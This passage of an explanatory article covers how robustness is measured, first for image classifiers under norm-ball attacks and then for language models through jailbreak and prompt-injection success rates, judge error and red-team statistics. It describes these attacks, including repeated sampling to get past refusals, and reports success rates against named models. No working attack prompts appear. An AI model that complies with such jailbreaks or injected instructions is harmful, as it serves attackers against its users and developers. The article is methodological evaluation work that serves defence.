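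The shapes of the balls explain part of this. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the 3,072 values in an image from black to full brightness. That change has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5, seven times the ℓ2 budget, and each of the 12 values changes by many times the ℓ∞ budget. The same ℓ1 budget spread evenly over the image would shift each value by only one level. Training under ℓ∞ never exposes a network to large changes in a few values.

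However, the ℓ∞-trained network does well under ℓ2. This fits an earlier result from Dong and colleagues, who tested defences under both norms in 2019 and found that adversarially trained networks kept some robustness to attacks they had not been trained on. Robustness can therefore transfer well between some pairs of balls and hardly at all between others.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to changes that norms describe poorly. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks limited by three norms, these included colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions, changes to the data in a JPEG file, and changes limited by LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception.

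Dai and colleagues score a network on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically against that attack, then multiplying by 100. If the specialist gets 50% right and the tested network gets 30%, the score is 60. The best network averaged 67.76 over all 180 attacks, but no network scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. They conclude that every network did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Elastic distortions and pixel movements were generally the hardest attacks to resist.

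Methods that improve the usual robustness figures did not reliably help. Networks with 50 or 101 layers generally scored lower than those with 18 or 34. Training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst one, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic distortions. A million generated training images raised the average and left the worst score about the same.

Both scores depend on which attacks are on the list. Adding more norm attacks would probably raise the average of a norm-trained network, while one difficult new attack can reduce the worst score to zero. A score of 3.30 is still strong evidence that these networks have weaknesses their norm-based figures do not reveal.

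### The case for norm balls

Supporters of norm balls can accept most of this evidence and still defend the test, because failing it is informative. If small changes preserve the true label, a model that errs on them has a fault that any attacker with at least that much freedom and enough access can exploit. A high risk over the ball therefore implies a high risk over every set that contains the ball. However, a model with low risk over the ball may still have high risk over a larger set, so passing the test is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

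Even as a necessary condition, robust accuracy applies to the model and not to the whole system around it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user after one attempt to upload a prohibited image. An attacker could not then run thousands of gradient steps on the site's model, so the white-box risk may overstate the danger.

With norm balls, evaluators also do not need to label altered images, because each altered image keeps the label of its original if ε is small enough. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the metric in 2014 for this reason. They wanted a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that the solutions had not carried over, because the best defences optimised the metric directly.

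A shared definition also makes results comparable. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had commonly tested new attacks on only two public models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that some attacks may have overfitted to those models. Fixed norms and budgets allowed the RobustBench team to collect more than 80 models that anyone could attack under the same rules. No similar agreement exists on how much elastic distortion to allow.

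Some wider perturbation sets are also precise enough to measure. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) limits a kind of average distance over all images, so an attacker can make smaller changes to easy images and larger changes to hard ones. Suppose half the images have an adversarial example at distance 0.2 and the other half at 0.6. An attacker limited to 0.5 on each image succeeds on half of them. If the limit of 0.5 applies to the root mean square distance instead, the attacker succeeds on all of them, because that distance is about 0.45.

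The attack generalises PGD. Under a root mean square limit, it changes images with larger gradients more, and it uses a version of the DLR loss that avoids wasting the perturbation budget on images already misclassified. Limiting the greatest distance instead gives the usual ball as a special case. This approach answers the complaint that real attackers can distribute their effort unevenly, but it still measures each change with a norm, so shifting an image by one pixel counts as a large change.

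### Whether wider tests preserve the ranking of models

The choice of ball would matter little for choosing a model if the same models did best in every ball. Scionis and colleagues score each network without picking a single ε. They divide the area under its curve of robust accuracy by the area under a reference curve, which uses, for each image, the largest distance that any network in the comparison withstood. Rankings based on the published scores can be compared using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

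The ℓ∞ ranking was a good guide to ℓ1 robustness for the ten ImageNet networks, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but almost useless for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, where the correlation was −0.01. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ was 14th under ℓ1. The mixture of training norms in the CIFAR-10 group only partly explains the low correlation. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained under ℓ∞, the correlation was still just 0.10 after excluding one that scored about 1% under both norms.

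The score can also reward a network for keeping an answer that is no longer right. The area includes budgets up to the largest distance that any network withstood on any image, and the true label may have changed at such distances.

In financial data, many changes within a norm ball are impossible. For example, an applicant can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories or alter records that someone else keeps. *FraudBench* (2026) compares models for financial risk assessment under several rules for handling impossible changes. On one dataset, LCLD, the decision-tree method XGBoost ranked first under an unrestricted attack, but a combination of several models ranked first once impossible inputs were removed. On another dataset, XGBoost stayed first but the order of the other models changed.

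Removing infeasible inputs after an attack can make a model look more robust than it is, because the search was not restricted to feasible inputs. In a test on a neural network in the same benchmark, very few successful attacks on LCLD remained after filtering, while attacks that applied the feasibility rules during the search did find feasible errors. The filtered result therefore reflected a weak search as well as a smaller perturbation set.

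Rankings for general use depend on how much weight robustness receives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) rates image classifiers on several qualities and combines them in one score. Replacing the benchmark's own robustness test with AutoAttack lowered the average robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04. The rank correlation between the two robustness measures was 0.64, but the overall ranking changed much more. A few adversarially trained models scored 0.6 to 0.7 under AutoAttack, far above the rest. As a result, robustness dominated the combined score, and only adversarially robust models reached the top five. A user who cares mainly about ordinary accuracy would need different weights.

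### Reading one published figure

C19, one of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 67.8% at 8/255. AutoAttack and their own largest combination of attacks both gave this result on 1,000 images.

C19's adversarial risk on the sample is at least 32.2%, but the attacks give no upper limit, so they do not show that the network is "67.8% robust". For each of the 322 failures, either the network misclassified the original image or an attack produced an altered image that it misclassified. The other 678 images survived these attacks, but no certificate shows that they are safe.

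The claim must also include the norm and budget. C19 keeps 70.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but only 10.4% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 10% against an attacker who may use any of the three norms. These results don't cover shifted, rotated or redrawn images.

A claim that C19 would protect a real product needs evidence that the product's attackers must start from random images and stay within 8/255. A claim that C19 classifies images as people do needs human labels for the altered images, and a claim that it is reliable needs C19's error rate on the inputs it will receive in use.

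Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence lowers the bound by 3.9 points for new images from the same source. The figure of 67.8% therefore supports the claim that the network's adversarial risk, including its ordinary mistakes, is at least 28.3% when an attacker with full knowledge of C19 may change every pixel value of a random CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255.

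## Attack success rates for language models

Researchers who test image classifiers disagree about which perturbation set to use, but each of the usual sets has a precise definition. For language models, there is no agreed perturbation set. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a phishing website, and an attack that gets the model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak. The attacker may reword the request completely or surround it with any other text, so closeness to the original wording doesn't matter. In prompt injection, a related attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

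The usual measure is the attack success rate. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, this is normally the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. A goal is one harmful request from a test list, and the attacker may try many prompts for each.

The number of tries matters because most chatbots choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The softmax function gives every word a positive probability of coming next. Unless the software discards unlikely words, the model therefore has at least a tiny chance of producing any given text, and an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed at any goal. A success rate should be reported with the number of attempts, much as robust accuracy should be reported with ε.

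### How the counting rule changes the rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. Some evaluators are stricter and require every attempt to succeed.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
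| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 65.1% | above 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | above 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 34.9% |

The success rate over many attempts depends on how the chance of success varies between goals, as well as on the average chance per attempt. Suppose the average is 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker achieves about 63% of goals with 100 attempts at each. If attacks always succeed on one goal in 100 and never on the rest, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

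*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe how the chance that a single attempt succeeds varies across goals. The share of goals that an attacker has not achieved after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is small if many goals have a chance close to zero. For a = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts divides that share by about 2.5.

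The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts, N, grows. In a study by Feng and colleagues, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the rates were 92.6% and 75.2%. Using only 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted 89.4% and 74.3%. Their average error over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method that treats each goal's observed success rate as its exact chance of success. The simpler method assumes that an attack with no success on a goal in 100 attempts will never succeed on it. But if the chance of success is 0.5% per attempt, there is a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

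A developer's figures show the same unevenness. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) gives success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operates a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Either some goals were much harder than others, or an attempt was likely to fail where earlier ones had failed. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

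### When the judge is wrong

An image classifier's answer can be checked against the image's label, but someone has to decide whether a language model's response gives the attacker what they wanted. Evaluators with thousands of responses usually leave this decision to an automated judge, often another language model.

Let q be the true success rate in a test with one attempt per goal. If the judge flags a share t of the real successes and a share u of the failures, the expected measured rate is

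t·q + u·(1 − q).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for one model, and 90% and 30% for the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

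False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and a judge catches 90% of the successes but also counts 5.8% of failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 6.6%, and 86% of the counted successes are actually failures.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges in one test, and the best, JADES, had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in another. JADES's designers created the first dataset, which might have favoured it, but the designers of a competing judge created the second.

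The weakest judge on the second dataset was right 85.5% of the time. People had labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successful, a rate of 22.1%. Mu's figures imply that the judge missed 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 30 others, so it flagged about 85 responses in total, or 25.8%. The two rates are close because the misses partly offset the false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much harsher conclusion. On 6,642 human-labelled responses, judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The difference probably arises mainly because people labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge recognises. The result shows that judges are poor at checking each other's positive verdicts, but their accuracy on all the responses in an evaluation could be much higher.

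A judge's false positives inflate success rates more when attacks are repeated, because one is enough to count a goal as achieved. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) audited one judge on the 20 requests where attacks succeeded least. Almost all the successes the judge had counted there were false, and these false successes made up about 1.4% of responses. If such errors were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success on 76% of goals, even against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate relied on heavy repetition. Its rate was the lowest after the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful.

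That correction can be too large when a goal has several flagged responses. If half of all flagged responses are harmful, a goal with one flagged response has a 50% chance of a real success, while a goal with five independent flagged responses has a 97% chance of at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

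Another remedy is to run the judge repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a success only if all ten evaluations agreed, which lowered measured rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single evaluation. When the researchers removed the judge's randomness, the number of evaluations made no difference, so they attribute the whole drop to inconsistent verdicts. But the stricter rate is not necessarily more accurate. A judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, and repetition does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The study also used only ten requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

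### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people make from attack success rates. Suppose one attack succeeds on 65% of the goals in a test and another succeeds on 40%. A descriptive claim is only that the first attack succeeded more often in this test. An inferential claim extends the result to a wider population, such as all requests of the same kind. An evaluative claim adds a judgement, for example that the first attack is better or, if the rates were measured on two models, that one model is safer.

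An inferential claim requires defining the quantity that the attack success rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues define it by a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and conditions such as the attacker's access and resources. The definition must also specify how to combine the results of several attempts into one verdict per goal. An evaluative claim also requires that the quantity reflect safety. The frequency of the word "hibiscus" in a model's responses, for example, can be measured precisely but has no bearing on safety.

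They argue that two attack success rates can be compared if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates are meant to measure are meaningful to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

A comparison published by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues in 2023 fails the condition of coherence because it gave two attacks different numbers of attempts. The new attack had a success rate of 89% and the established one 31%. The new attack succeeded on a goal if any of 392 responses did, while the established attack had a single response. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

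Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often harmful requests succeed through repetition alone. An earlier evaluation of 17 attacks had found that unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B. When they sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request, at least one succeeded for 83% of requests. The best attack in the earlier evaluation had achieved 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of the attack's apparent advantage over the 31% baseline came from the extra attempts.

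The phrase "at least one success" can refer to different calculations. Suppose two prompt templates each work on a different half of the goals. The best single template has a success rate of 50%, but the rate is 100% if a goal counts as a success when at least one template works on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that used the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

An attack success rate can be a poor measure because of the requests used to test the model. In the evaluation of 17 attacks, success rates exceeded 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of the ten requests in that category would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something. A high success rate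 on such requests is weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

Judge error can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. When scored by a language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Using the same judge for both models does not ensure a fair comparison, because its errors may depend on each model's style of answering. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

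Journalists often ignore both conditions when they compare models. A table in VentureBeat puts a one-attempt rate of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 next to 89% for a pre-patch version of GPT-5. The table lists different attack procedures for the two models, so the figures do not show which model is harder to attack.

### What a test without failures shows

A developer may run hundreds of harmful prompts and observe no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

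(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described for medical research in 1983. If there are no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how often an unsafe model would pass a red-team evaluation, which tests a system by attacking it. The table gives the chance of seeing no failures and the number of trials needed to bring that chance below 5%.

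| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur also asks how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no failures in 520 trials is 13.7 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. With at most 100,000 trials, seeing no failures cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that.

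On this basis Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. That is correct for the 1% case, but there both results favour the lower rate, because at 1% we would expect about five failures in 520 trials. A single failure counts against the model only when it is more than we would expect at the lower rate.

These calculations assume independent trials, but lists of test prompts often contain many variations on a few templates. If 300 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 88 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

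The bound also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Kaur compared two standard test lists with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that prompts within a list were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The lists therefore do not represent ordinary use. They might still resemble the prompts of real attackers, but no large public collection of those exists. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the statistics of extreme values to extrapolate from a test to the much larger number of queries after release. Its forecasts likewise rely on past queries being representative of future ones.

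Kaur's audit of eight public test suites found that seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to test for a failure rate of 1%, and none had the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts. The suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures come from sample sizes alone, and the suites do not all measure the same thing, since one tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

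Kaur also reviewed nine developers' reports from 2023 to 2025. Only one gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for any harm rate. That report, for Claude 2, listed four failures among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 is unknown. The report therefore supports a rate per prompt but not the rate per response that users would experience.

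An attacker who adapts to the model's answers can provide more evidence per trial, but the whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how differently the campaign performs against safe and unsafe models. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe, but developers seldom report this measurement.

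### An average over chosen attacks

Even a perfectly measured success rate differs from adversarial risk. For a goal g and a prompt x, let h(g, x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful response. With one attempt per goal, a test estimates

E over g of E over x from the tested attacks of h(g, x),

whereas the counterpart of adversarial risk is

E over g of max over all permitted x of h(g, x).

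Suppose one in a million of the prompts an attack generates always works, whatever the goal, and the rest never work. A test of 300 trials will almost certainly find no successful attacks, but an attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it and share it. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average success rate across prompts, which doesn't limit how often the best prompt succeeds.

Like the surrogate risk of an image attack, the true success rate of the tested prompts cannot exceed the worst case. However, the judge may count harmless responses as successes, which can push the measured rate above the worst case. Apart from sampling error, the measured rate is a lower bound on the worst case only after someone has confirmed that the counted responses are harmful.

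### Finding flaws and tracking change

One confirmed harmful response proves that a failure is possible, whatever the success rate, and developers can study the example and repair the fault. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because it doesn't require an estimate of how common the failure is. Kaur defends the success rates as well, and calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection.

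Rates are also useful for tracking a model across versions, if the goals, judge and number of attempts stay the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 100 independent requests would be enough to show that a difference this large was not due to chance. The difference is good evidence of improvement on that set, but the remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

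A fixed test can lose its value if developers train on its prompts, but scores on a new test can't be compared directly with older figures. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, "assessed, in part, using a new benchmark". Such a comparison is sound if both models are run on the new benchmark.

In September 2026, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The remark concerns tests of the model's own conduct, but the reasoning applies equally to attacks.

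Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, show that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent draws from a wider population of attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate in that population is 2.3%. On a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8.
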